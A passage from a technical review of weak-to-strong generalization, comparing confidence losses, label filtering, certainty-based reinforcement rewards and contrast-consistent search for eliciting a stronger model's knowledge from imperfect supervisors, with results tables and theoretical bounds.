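*H*(*p*) = −[*p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)],

which is largest at *p* = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Both methods push the student away from 0.5, but they treat hesitant answers differently. The entropy penalty barely moves a student that is close to 0.5, while a hardened answer moves it most.

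Suppose the weak label is again 0.3 and the entropy penalty has a weight of 0.75. A student that starts at 0.55 drifts down and ends up agreeing with the label, while one that starts anywhere above about 0.6 settles near 0.9. With the confidence loss, using hardened answers and a threshold of one half, both students settle at 0.825. Entropy minimization therefore preserves a student's disagreement with the label only when the student is fairly confident, while the confidence loss also preserves disagreements held with little confidence. Burns and colleagues found that entropy minimization and a simpler penalty based on (*p* − 0.5)² both helped in early tests with linear probes, but in finetuning neither usually matched the confidence loss.

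Self-training relies on the student's own answers more than the confidence loss does. The student first learns from the weak labels, then relabels the data, and a fresh copy of the student trains on the new labels. This corresponds to *α* = 1 in the later rounds, so the weak labels affect the result only through what the first student learned from them.

The most similar method is a "bootstrapping" loss that Reed and colleagues proposed in 2014 for mislabelled data, which also trains a model on a mixture of the given label and its own prediction. Burns and colleagues point out that a weak supervisor's errors are harder to deal with than randomly flipped labels, because they depend on the question. Such errors are systematic, so a model can learn them instead of averaging them out as it can with random errors.

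They also tried a product loss, whose target is proportional to the product of the student's and the supervisor's probabilities. In the example, the products are 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for "true" and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for "false", so the target is 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. That is close to the confidence loss's target of 0.825, but the product target keeps falling as the student moves towards it. If the supervisor leans towards "false", the target is always below the student's current probability for "true", so the product loss slows the student's move towards "false" but doesn't stop it. The loss beat ordinary finetuning on two language tasks but did much worse than the main confidence loss. It needs no threshold, so Burns and colleagues suggest that it might be easier to adapt to generated text.

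### Results with the GPT-4 family

On the 22 language tasks, plain finetuning on weak labels already recovered more than 20% of the performance gap, even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students. The confidence loss helped most where the gap was widest. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student came close to the strong ceiling. (The introduction to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives a higher starting point, about half the gap, for plain finetuning of GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2.)

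Small students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. It also failed to help, or did harm, when student and supervisor were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

The team tuned its methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets and held out GPT-4 and about half of the tasks, so the main result is not just a product of tuning on the test cases. However, they checked students against ground truth many times during development. A developer without correct labels could not use such checks to choose *α*, or to choose between the confidence loss and its alternatives.

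The other two kinds of task, chess and the comparisons used to train ChatGPT, were harder. In chess, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when they were only slightly larger than their supervisors, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. Training a chain of models, each on the labels of the one before, helped in chess. On the ChatGPT comparisons, plain finetuning recovered about 10% of the gap, and PGR almost never exceeded 20%, even for models close in size. The best results on both tasks came from methods other than the confidence loss. A chess student produces a move, so there are no two classes to balance.

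### Overfitting to the supervisor

Overfitting usually means that a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Students trained on weak labels can also get worse by learning the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw this on the ChatGPT comparisons, where they trained for a single epoch, so the student saw each example only once. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy against the correct labels often rose at first and then fell well before the epoch ended, which memorising particular examples can't explain.

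To measure the damage, they stopped training each student when it did best on correct labels. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the ChatGPT comparisons and 15 points on the language tasks, compared with training to the end. A developer without correct labels could only stop when the student best matched held-out weak labels, which on the language tasks was still 10 points worse than stopping by correct labels.

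The confidence loss removed much of this problem. For large gaps on the language tasks, using ground truth instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training improved results by 15 points under plain finetuning, but by only about 5 points with the confidence loss.

The students' agreement with their supervisors gives more direct evidence of copying. If a supervisor is right on 60 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 80, the student must have copied at least 20 of the 40 mistakes. Students finetuned without the confidence loss often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than the supervisors were right. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the true answers more than with the labels it had trained on.

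That pattern fits the reason for using the loss. If the loss only weakened the influence of all the labels, we would expect the student to stop copying right answers as well as wrong ones. Standard ways of limiting how closely a model fits its data, such as stronger weight decay and dropout, brought no significant improvement. But large students are already bad at copying small models' errors, and Burns and colleagues suspect that limiting the fit could matter more when the supervisor is easier to imitate.

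### Tests on open models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It dropped four datasets on which every model was nearly perfect, and the students beat their supervisors on all 21 that remained. Adding the confidence loss, with *α* = 0.5, gave better results than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21.

EleutherAI calls this weak evidence that the loss helps on a typical dataset. A *t*-test on the average difference gave *p* = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave *p* = 0.079. Yet if the loss made no difference, 16 or more wins out of 21 would occur only about 1% of the time. The signed-rank test gives weaker evidence because it accounts for the size of each difference, so the drops on the other five datasets must have been larger than the typical gain.

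The group also tried an entropy penalty, two rounds of self-training, and a "confidence window", which skips examples on which the student is already confident. None of these consistently helped. EleutherAI suggests that plain finetuning may elicit nearly all of the student's knowledge about these tasks. PGR could still be below 1 in that case, because the strong ceiling model is trained on correct labels and may learn something new from them.

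It also points out that its models may be too small to show the effect. It roughly estimates that the student took about 250 times as much computation to train as the supervisor, assuming that training computation grows with the square of model size. That is a gap in the range where Burns and colleagues also found little benefit. The widest gap in the original experiment was about ten million times.

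Some later tests used larger students. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained Qwen-14B on labels from either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B. They used three of the original datasets: science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and common-sense questions about a story (CosmosQA). The table gives the PGR with plain finetuning and with the confidence loss.

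| Task | GPT-2 labels, plain | GPT-2 labels, confidence loss | Qwen-1.8B labels, plain | Qwen-1.8B labels, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 46% | 61% | 45% | 59% |
| BoolQ | 4% | −11% | 18% | 33% |
| CosmosQA | 21% | 27% | 21% | 21% |

On BoolQ, the loss helped less with GPT-2 as the supervisor, even though the gap between supervisor and student was wider, and the student ended up less accurate than GPT-2. GPT-2 answered only 65% of those questions correctly, so perhaps the student hadn't learned the right task from its labels before the loss began to reinforce the student's own answers.

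Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) got worse results in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They mostly studied supervisors that label unfamiliar material, such as a model trained on Indian medical exams that then labels American ones. The confidence loss did worse than plain finetuning in six of seven text experiments, including both that used familiar material. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student on familiar product reviews, PGR fell from 53% to 27%. The exception was a medical task on which the supervisor's accuracy was only 1.9 percentage points below the ceiling.

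Their largest student, Meditron-70B, had 140 times as many weights as its supervisor, and the loss made almost no difference to it (17.2% with it, 17.5% without). A large student is therefore not enough for the loss to help. But these tests don't rule out a large benefit at the original scale, because the gap in computation, about 20,000-fold by EleutherAI's rule, is much wider than EleutherAI's own but still far short of ten million.

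The gains look most reliable on SciQ. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five small models, each supervising Qwen-7B on that dataset. The confidence loss raised PGR for all five, by between 4 and 17 points. But Burns and colleagues give SciQ as an example of a task that pretraining very likely covered, so a student's answers may be unusually trustworthy there.

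### Changing the weight or the loss

A fixed *α* gives the student's answer the same weight whether the student is nearly certain or close to guessing. *Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed an adaptive version for image models that sets the weight separately for each example, to let the student rely on its own prediction where that seems more trustworthy. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 categories, the adaptive loss beat the fixed one by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of accuracy in all five pairs of differently designed models that used only weak labels.

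However, the formula they print doesn't match that aim. On a yes-or-no question where the student disagrees with its supervisor, it gives the student's answer a weight equal to one minus the student's confidence. In the running example that weight is 0.1, which makes the target 0.37, so training pushes the student toward the supervisor's answer. The weight never rises above one half, and it shrinks as the student becomes more confident. This may partly explain why the adaptive loss did worse than the fixed one in four of the six comparisons by Lang and colleagues and in five of the seven text experiments by Jeon and colleagues.

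Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, changed how the student learns from the weak label itself. Their reverse cross-entropy swaps the roles of label and prediction:

−[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)].

With *q* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.9, this pulls the student's log-odds down by about 0.08 instead of 0.6. If the supervisor is nearly certain, with *q* = 0.01, the pull is about 0.4. A confident student's prediction therefore changes little unless the label is also confident. With enough training, the loss would still make the student confident in the supervisor's answer, so it works only if training stops in time or other examples prevent this.

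Yao and colleagues tested reverse cross-entropy on human and AI judgements of which reply is more helpful or harmless, using GPT-2 models of different sizes. It matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12 settings. Adding the confidence loss to ordinary cross-entropy helped modestly on the harmlessness data, and adding it to reverse cross-entropy worked better still. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) combines the ordinary and reverse losses according to how far the supervisor's label is from 0.5.

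Lang and colleagues instead trained the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student's own answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the student learns from the weak label, smoothed towards the labels of similar questions. This method beat the confidence loss on all three tasks with both supervisors. On BoolQ with GPT-2's labels, it raised the PGR from −11% to 15%. But the student had to learn to make this prediction from a different dataset with correct labels, so the method depends on this ability carrying over from questions people can check to questions they can't.

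### Answers in free-form text

The confidence loss was designed for yes-or-no answers, where committing to an answer has a clear meaning. A model that writes text chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and a correct answer can usually be worded in many ways. High confidence in the next token may only mean that the phrase is common. The rule that half of each batch is true also has no obvious counterpart for generated text.

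Cui and colleagues applied the loss at each step of the text in a slot-filling task, in which a model extracts details such as a restaurant's name from a request to a home assistant. The student was Llama-2-7B, with the same five supervisors as before. The loss had helped with every supervisor on SciQ, but here it lowered PGR for four of the five. The results varied a lot between runs, partly because the supervisors were already close to the ceiling. The loss helped slightly in the paper's own method, which combines several supervisors and estimates how uncertain their labels are, raising PGR from 63% to 67% with five supervisors. Jeon and colleagues left the confidence loss out of their text-generation experiments because, they said, the outputs of the weak and strong models didn't line up.

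Students can get stuck near their supervisor's level on tasks where they generate answers. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), Llama 3 70B recovered only 7% of the gap on grade-school mathematics problems when a model with 8 billion weights supervised it. The paper's training framework raised this to 120%, so the student beat the strong ceiling, the model trained on correct labels.

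A confidence reward may have less room to improve newer models. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B supervise Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics. The supervisor solved 4% of the problems. The student solved 19% before any training, 26.0% after training on randomly chosen weak answers, and 27.4% after training on correct ones. Plain training on weak answers recovered about 94% of the gap between the supervisor and the student trained on correct answers (the performance gap recovered, or PGR). Much of that came from ability the student already showed before training, so the high PGR is a poor measure of how well training overcame the supervisor's errors.

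They improved the result a little, to 26.6%, by selecting which weak answers to train on. A small neural network predicted from the supervisor's internal activations whether each answer was right, and the student trained only on the highest-scoring answers. They trained the network on a different dataset with correct labels, and it transferred well between datasets with the same format but less well between formats, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Burns and colleagues had tried a cruder filter, keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, and found that it stopped helping once the labels were 70% to 80% accurate. Using activations works better, but a human reviewer has none that the network could use, so with human labels the method would need some other way to identify which ones to trust.

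## When a model's confidence is evidence that it is right

The confidence loss helps only if the student is right in most of the disagreements that the loss preserves. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose a calibrated student answers 100 yes-or-no questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right, while its supervisor gets 90 right. If the two never make the same mistake, they disagree on 30 questions, and the student is right on only 10 of those. On yes-or-no questions, the student is right in most of the disagreements exactly when it is more accurate than the supervisor on the same questions. Confidence is therefore useful if it identifies the questions on which the student is more accurate than its supervisor.

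### Classes with a gap between them

In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, Grandvalet and Bengio used the entropy penalty for a slightly different problem, in which some examples have correct labels and the rest have none. Unlabelled examples can't help a classifier without an assumption about how inputs relate to labels, so they explicitly assumed that the classes are well separated, with few examples in between. A boundary that runs through a region with many examples leaves many of them with a probability near 0.5, where entropy is high, so the penalty pushes the boundary into the gap between classes.

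They simulated two overlapping clusters, one for each class. The penalty lowered the average error to 14.1%, from 14.9% for a classifier that ignored the unlabelled examples, and it helped most when the clusters overlapped little. They then moved the true boundary so that it cut each cluster in half, and the clusters no longer helped predict the labels. The penalty did no harm there, but only because they chose its weight by cross-validation on correctly labelled examples, which set it close to zero. Cross-validation on weak labels doesn't protect against this harm, because it favours whatever weight best reproduces the supervisor's labels.

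For a language model, the relevant clusters are in its activations. If a student's activations separate flawed programs from sound ones, greater confidence should sharpen that distinction. But it may instead sharpen the distinction between commented and uncommented programs if the activations separate those more clearly, and the entropy penalty is equally low in both cases.

### How a student can correct its labels

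In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) use neighbours, rather than confidence, to explain how a student can correct wrong labels. Neighbours are inputs that the student should treat alike, such as paraphrases of the same review. Suppose the wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, and the student gives neighbours the same answer. Reproducing the wrong labels would then mean getting many correctly labelled examples wrong, which training penalizes.

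The formal condition is called expansion. Within one class, let *G* be the examples with correct labels and *B* those with wrong ones. For every large enough set *U* of examples in *G* that a student might get right, the neighbours of *U*, written *N*(*U*), must satisfy

P(*N*(*U*) | *B*) > *c* P(*U* | *G*).

A larger *c* means that the correctly labelled examples reach more of the wrongly labelled ones. If the supervisor mislabels a fraction *α* of the class, and the student fits the labels reasonably well and always treats neighbours alike, its true error is at most

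(disagreement with the weak labels) + *α*(1 − 3*c*/2).

When *α* = 0.2, *c* = 1 and the student disagrees with 18% of its labels, its error is at most 0.08. Without expansion, we could conclude only that it is at most 0.38.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan tested the theory on film reviews, using a crude supervisor. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text model. The table covers only reviews that received a label, and the student's errors are the worst of five runs.

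| True class | Measured *c* | Supervisor's error | Limit from the theory | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the supervisor on positive ones, where the theory gave no guarantee of improvement. The result also depends on the student's representation, since a student that only counts words could copy the supervisor exactly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible."

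Expansion may not hold when errors are systematic. A reviewer who accepts the "/safedir" program will probably accept other programs with the same kind of check, so the program's closest neighbours will probably have wrong labels too. The student can still correct the mistake if it also treats the program like other kinds of flawed programs, which the reviewer catches.

### Gains from disagreement

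A simpler inequality comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them.

Error and disagreement are each an average squared difference between numerical predictions. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and its disagreement with the student is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

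The proof is geometric. Of all the functions the student could learn, training selects the one closest to the supervisor. Suppose the set of these functions includes the truth and is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Then the supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees, and a version of Pythagoras's theorem gives the inequality.

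Suppose the student is a linear function of fixed features, and the supervisor's predictions are the truth plus two uncorrelated kinds of error. The first kind adds 0.20 to the supervisor's squared error, and the student can express it exactly. The second adds 0.10, and the student cannot express it at all. Training copies the first kind and drops the second, so the student's squared error is 0.20, compared with the supervisor's 0.30. The student improves on the supervisor only by failing to reproduce some of its mistakes. A capable model can probably represent a reviewer's consistent mistakes, in which case training it to fit the labels as closely as possible will copy them.

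The theorem assumes squared loss, a convex set that contains the truth, and a student that reaches the exact minimum over the whole data distribution. The set is convex if training adjusts only a final linear layer, but not if it adjusts the whole network. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version, with extra error terms, for finite data and a student that can only approximate the truth. In their experiments on synthetic data and molecular properties, the student's gain closely matched its disagreement with the supervisor.

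The inequality is attractive because a developer can measure disagreement without correct labels. But it applies only to disagreement that remains after the student has fitted its labels as well as it can. A student that has learned an irrelevant feature, or has barely been trained, may disagree with its supervisor just as much and be less accurate.

For classification, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a limit in the other direction. Let *D* be the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the supervisor's predictions and the student's, which is their cross-entropy minus the supervisor's own entropy. Ordinary finetuning on weak labels minimizes *D*. For some constant *C*,

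|student's error − supervisor's error| ≤ *C*√*D*.

If the model fits the weak labels perfectly, *D* = 0 and there is no gain, so any improvement depends on training not fully achieving its objective.

The student's calibration error is similarly limited. On a scale from 0 to 2, it differs from the supervisor's by at most 2√(1 − *e*^(−*D*)). At *D* = 0.01 this limit is about 0.2, or 10 percentage points in the average gap between confidence and accuracy on yes-or-no questions. A student that closely imitates an overconfident supervisor therefore becomes overconfident too, and its confidence becomes a poorer guide to which labels it should overrule.

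### Why theory favours confident students

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* drops two of the assumptions that Charikar and colleagues needed, that the student's set of functions is convex and that it contains the truth. It averages over the randomness in training both models and obtains

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement + *ε*.

The remainder *ε* is zero if the student's predictions match a suitable average over all the supervisors that could have led to that student. On this account, a student can do better than its supervisor by averaging out errors that arose by chance in the supervisor's training. In a test, several supervisors were trained on separate portions of the data, and students trained on their combined labels had lower test loss. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that every supervisor makes.

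For cross-entropy, one can rewrite the inequality with the student's entropy on the right-hand side. Lower entropy then reduces the upper bound on the student's error, and the paper takes this as support for the confidence loss.

That conclusion needs qualifying because *ε* also depends on the student's confidence. *ε* is the student's typical distance from the truth multiplied by the typical gap between its log-probabilities and the averaged supervisor's. That gap grows without limit as the student's probabilities approach 0 and 1. If the student is right on every question, its distance from the truth shrinks faster than the gap grows, so *ε* approaches zero. If it remains wrong on a fixed share of questions, *ε* grows without limit and the inequality guarantees nothing. The theory therefore favours confidence only if the student's confident answers are right, which is the assumption that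 needed support.

The paper's experiments are also inconclusive. In 12 comparisons on judgements of harmless and helpful replies, the confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy in 7, and by more than one percentage point in only 2. The paper's own loss, which combines ordinary and reverse cross-entropy, beat the confidence loss in 11 of the 12.

With enough training, reverse cross-entropy alone makes the student certain of whichever answer the supervisor rates as more likely, even if the difference is slight or the answer is wrong. When the researchers squeezed the weak labels towards 0.5 by a factor of up to 1,000, accuracy stayed high with reverse cross-entropy but fell rapidly with ordinary cross-entropy.

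Reverse KL divergence subtracts the student's entropy from reverse cross-entropy, which moves the minimum for a fixed label *q* to *p* = *q*. Yao and colleagues prove that with reverse KL the student beats its supervisor by at least the amount the two disagree, if the student's set of functions is convex and contains the true function. Reverse KL did better than ordinary KL in all 12 of their settings. They warn that reverse KL concentrates on the supervisor's confident predictions and may therefore amplify extreme noise and the supervisor's biases. That could happen with the reviewer of the "/safedir" program, who was sure.

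### Choosing which labels to use

A developer can also use confidence to decide which label to train on for each question. The method in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* does this, and it relies on the assumption that the student's estimate of what it knows generalizes to new questions. Lang and colleagues tested this by comparing a predictor trained on ARC, a set of school science questions with correct labels, with predictors trained on the same kind of question as the test. The scores are AUROCs, as percentages.

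| Test questions | Trained on the same kind | Trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Science (SciQ) | 92 | 89 |
| Questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 85 | 79 |
| Common sense about a story (CosmosQA) | 88 | 80 |
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande) | 73 | 64 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 69 | 48 |

The predictor trained on ARC remained useful on SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA. On CosmosQA with Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, the full method recovered 45% of the gap. Without the predictor, it recovered only 21%, the same as plain finetuning. But on mathematics, the predictor did slightly worse than guessing. WinoGrande and GSM8K are also the two sets that the student found hardest. That is a bad sign for elicitation, where the estimate has to hold on questions harder than any with reliable labels.

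Uzunoğlu and colleagues judge the supervisor's answers instead of the student's. They compare their trust function, a small network that takes the supervisor's activations as input, with a simpler filter that keeps the answers to which the supervisor gave the highest probability. The table shows the student's accuracy after training on equal numbers of examples.

| Task | Supervisor and student | Random weak labels | Most confident | Most trusted | Correct labels |
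|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B | 74.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | 19.6% | 20.7% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

In these pairs, choosing labels by the supervisor's stated confidence was hardly better than choosing them at random, while the supervisor's activations held much more information about whether it was right. Confidence was a better filter with Qwen3-4B as the chess student, where it raised accuracy from 27.0% to 36.9%, slightly more than the trust function did.

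Oddly, the chess student did better with filtered weak labels than with correct ones. About 95% of the chosen labels were correct, and the chosen puzzles were easier than average. Difficulty doesn't explain this student's gain, though, because random puzzles of matching difficulty gave only 35.9% accuracy. Replacing the few "wrong" moves with the official answers lowered accuracy slightly, to 43.6%, apparently because some of the replaced moves were good alternatives. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from which examples the filter chose, so the student's final accuracy is a poor measure of how well the filter detects errors. On the harder mathematics problems, only 69% of the chosen labels were correct.

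Both methods assume that a learned estimate of reliability stays accurate on new questions, rather than that a model is more likely to be right when it is more confident. Their assumption is at least easier to test.

### Certainty as a reward

A filter uses a model's confidence without changing it. Reinforcement learning can reward confidence directly, and training may then raise it in ways unrelated to whether the model's answers are right.

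Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards a model only for its own certainty. The model writes seven solutions to each problem, and training makes the solutions with above-average certainty more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The measure, self-certainty, compares the model's prediction at each token with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary *V*. If the model gives token *j* the probability *p*ⱼ, the score is

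−(1/|*V*|) Σⱼ log(|*V*| *p*ⱼ),

averaged over the whole solution.

Suppose there were only four possible tokens. Equal probabilities score 0. A probability of 0.97 for one token and 0.01 for each of the others scores about 2.1, while 0.9997 for one and 0.0001 for each of the others scores about 5.5. Going from 0.97 to 0.9997 hardly affects what the model will write, but it more than doubles the reward. The score has no upper limit, and it doesn't depend on the correct answer.

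Related methods reward other signs of confidence. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) rewarded low entropy at each token. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), by Zuo and colleagues (2025), samples several of the model's answers to an unlabelled question and rewards those that match the most common answer.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset with different rewards and compared the results. The first two tests in the table cover mathematics and the third covers programming.

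| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% |
| Most common answer | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% |

On mathematics, rewarding agreement worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, and rewarding self-certainty was only slightly worse. On programming, which this training did not include, rewarding self-certainty worked best.

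Rewarding a model for giving consistent answers can improve its accuracy. Suppose a model faces 100 yes-or-no questions. On 70 of them it gives the right answer 70% of the time, and on the other 30 it gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, so its average accuracy is 61%. If training makes it always give its more common answer, accuracy rises to 70%. Before training, its answers were slightly more consistent on the 70 questions than on the 30, so consistency carried some information about where the model was right. After training, its answers are fully consistent on every question, so that information is gone. The gain in accuracy came from the information in the model's confidence, and repeating the training would not produce another gain. A model that answered "yes" to every question would also earn the full reward, regardless of its accuracy.

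### Gains that depend on the model

Many of the best results come from Qwen models, and researchers disagree about how to interpret them. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that even rewards unrelated to correctness could improve the mathematics scores of some Qwen models, but often did little for other families. If random rewards help, an improvement under a confidence reward is weak evidence that a model's confidence indicates correctness. But Zhao and colleagues also report gains from Intuitor with Llama and OLMo models.

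In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models from both families on MATH. The table gives average accuracy on 12 sets of mathematics and science questions.

| Model | No training | Self-certainty (Intuitor) | Most common answer (TTRL) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
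| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 43.8% |

Rewarding self-certainty achieved most of the possible improvement on the Qwen models but almost none on Llama. Rewarding the most common answer did nearly as well as rewarding correct answers on all three models. The Qwen objection therefore seems much stronger against self-certainty than against agreement, although even rewarding correct answers improved Llama by only about three points.

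The size of some Qwen gains also suggests that the models weren't learning to tell right from wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 33% on GSM8K to between 76% and 80% under every reward that Lu and colleagues tried. In the Intuitor paper, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smaller of the two models, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on the same test. It had tended to produce repetitive text, so much of the improvement must have come from learning to write coherent solutions. That counts as elicitation, but it doesn't show that a confidence reward would help a student overrule a reviewer's mistake.

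### Rising certainty, falling accuracy

The gains from self-certainty may not last. Lu and colleagues continued training with Intuitor and saw accuracy rise early and then decline in all three models. In their runs with Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell to zero. They cite three other studies from 2025 and 2026 that found the same early rise and later decline under rewards based on a model's own outputs.

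A further experiment suggests that the effect of rewarding certainty depends on which tokens are rewarded, which the average does not show. Lu and colleagues sorted the tokens of each solution by certainty and rewarded the model for only one band of them. Rewarding the most certain tenth brought quick gains and then a steep decline. Rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the early improvement and ended at about 60% accuracy. This may be because a model can easily become surer of tokens it was already sure of, while a solution is more likely to go wrong at the uncertain ones.

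Selective Internal Feedback (SIF) compares the model's certainty in different solutions to the same problem at several levels, from the tokens it is most certain of to those it is least certain of. One solution beats another if the model is more certain of it at enough of these levels, and a solution earns a reward if it beats at least three quarters of the others. The reward doesn't depend on the size of the lead, so extreme certainty on a few tokens doesn't increase it.

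SIF reduced the decline without fully preventing it. Average accuracy fell from a peak of 46.6% to 45.3% by the end of training on Qwen3-1.7B, and from 26.9% to 26.2% on Llama. It didn't fall on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Both Qwen models finished training more accurate than the same models trained on correct answers, which is another reason to doubt that these tests mainly measure how well a reward identifies the truth.

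The Intuitor results in the table come from the point in each run where accuracy on validation problems was highest. Finding that point requires the correct answers to those problems. A developer without them could track only the model's certainty, which was still rising in the two runs where accuracy fell to zero.

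## Consistency between a statement and its negation

A model can become certain of almost anything, but the truth must also be logically consistent. If "this program is correct" is true, then "this program is incorrect" is false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) uses this rule to search for a model's representation of truth without labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains only a linear probe, so unlike Intuitor it can't inflate the model's certainty, but the probe may still find a feature other than truth.

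### How the search works

CCS needs a set of yes-or-no questions and access to the model's activations. It has five steps.

1. Complete each question twice, once with "yes" and once with "no". The two texts form a contrast pair. For the "/safedir" program, they could be "Is this program correct? Yes" and "Is this program correct? No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at the last token.
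3. Average the activations of all the "yes" texts and subtract this average from each of them. Do the same for the "no" texts.
4. Fit a linear probe that converts activations into a probability that the text is true. Call this probability *p*⁺ for the "yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "no" text.
5. Answer each question using the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which both estimate the probability that the answer is "yes".

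The third step keeps a probe from using the last word of each text as a shortcut. In every pair, one text is true and the other false, but one also ends in "yes" and the other in "no". A probe that detected only the last word would give 1 and 0 on every question, which is perfectly confident and consistent. After the subtraction, the "yes" texts and the "no" texts no longer form two separate clusters.

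The probe minimizes this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term encourages the two probabilities to add up to 1 (consistency), and the second encourages at least one of them to be close to 0 (confidence). Three cases show why CCS needs both terms.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
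| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe could score perfectly on the consistency term alone by always answering 0.5, and on the confidence term alone by rejecting every text.

### Which end means "true"

A probe that gives a pair 0.9 and 0.1 has the same loss as one that gives it 0.1 and 0.9. CCS therefore sorts the questions into two groups but can't determine which group has the answer "yes". In their tests, Burns, Ye and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. This uses one bit of information from the correct labels and prevents any probe from scoring below 50%.

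They also describe a way to do without that bit. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one is true and the other is false. Joining them with "and" gives a false statement, so the group it falls into must be the false one. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used the logic of "and" to make CCS fully unsupervised. The test with "and" doesn't distinguish the model's view from the reviewer's, because a sensible reviewer who rejects one of two programs also rejects "both programs are correct".

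### The first results

Burns, Ye and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, completing stories and answering questions about a passage. They compared CCS with asking the model directly and adjusting its answers to split evenly between the two options. They used a linear probe trained on correct labels as an upper bound. The table gives average accuracies.

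| Model | Asking the model | CCS | Probe with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
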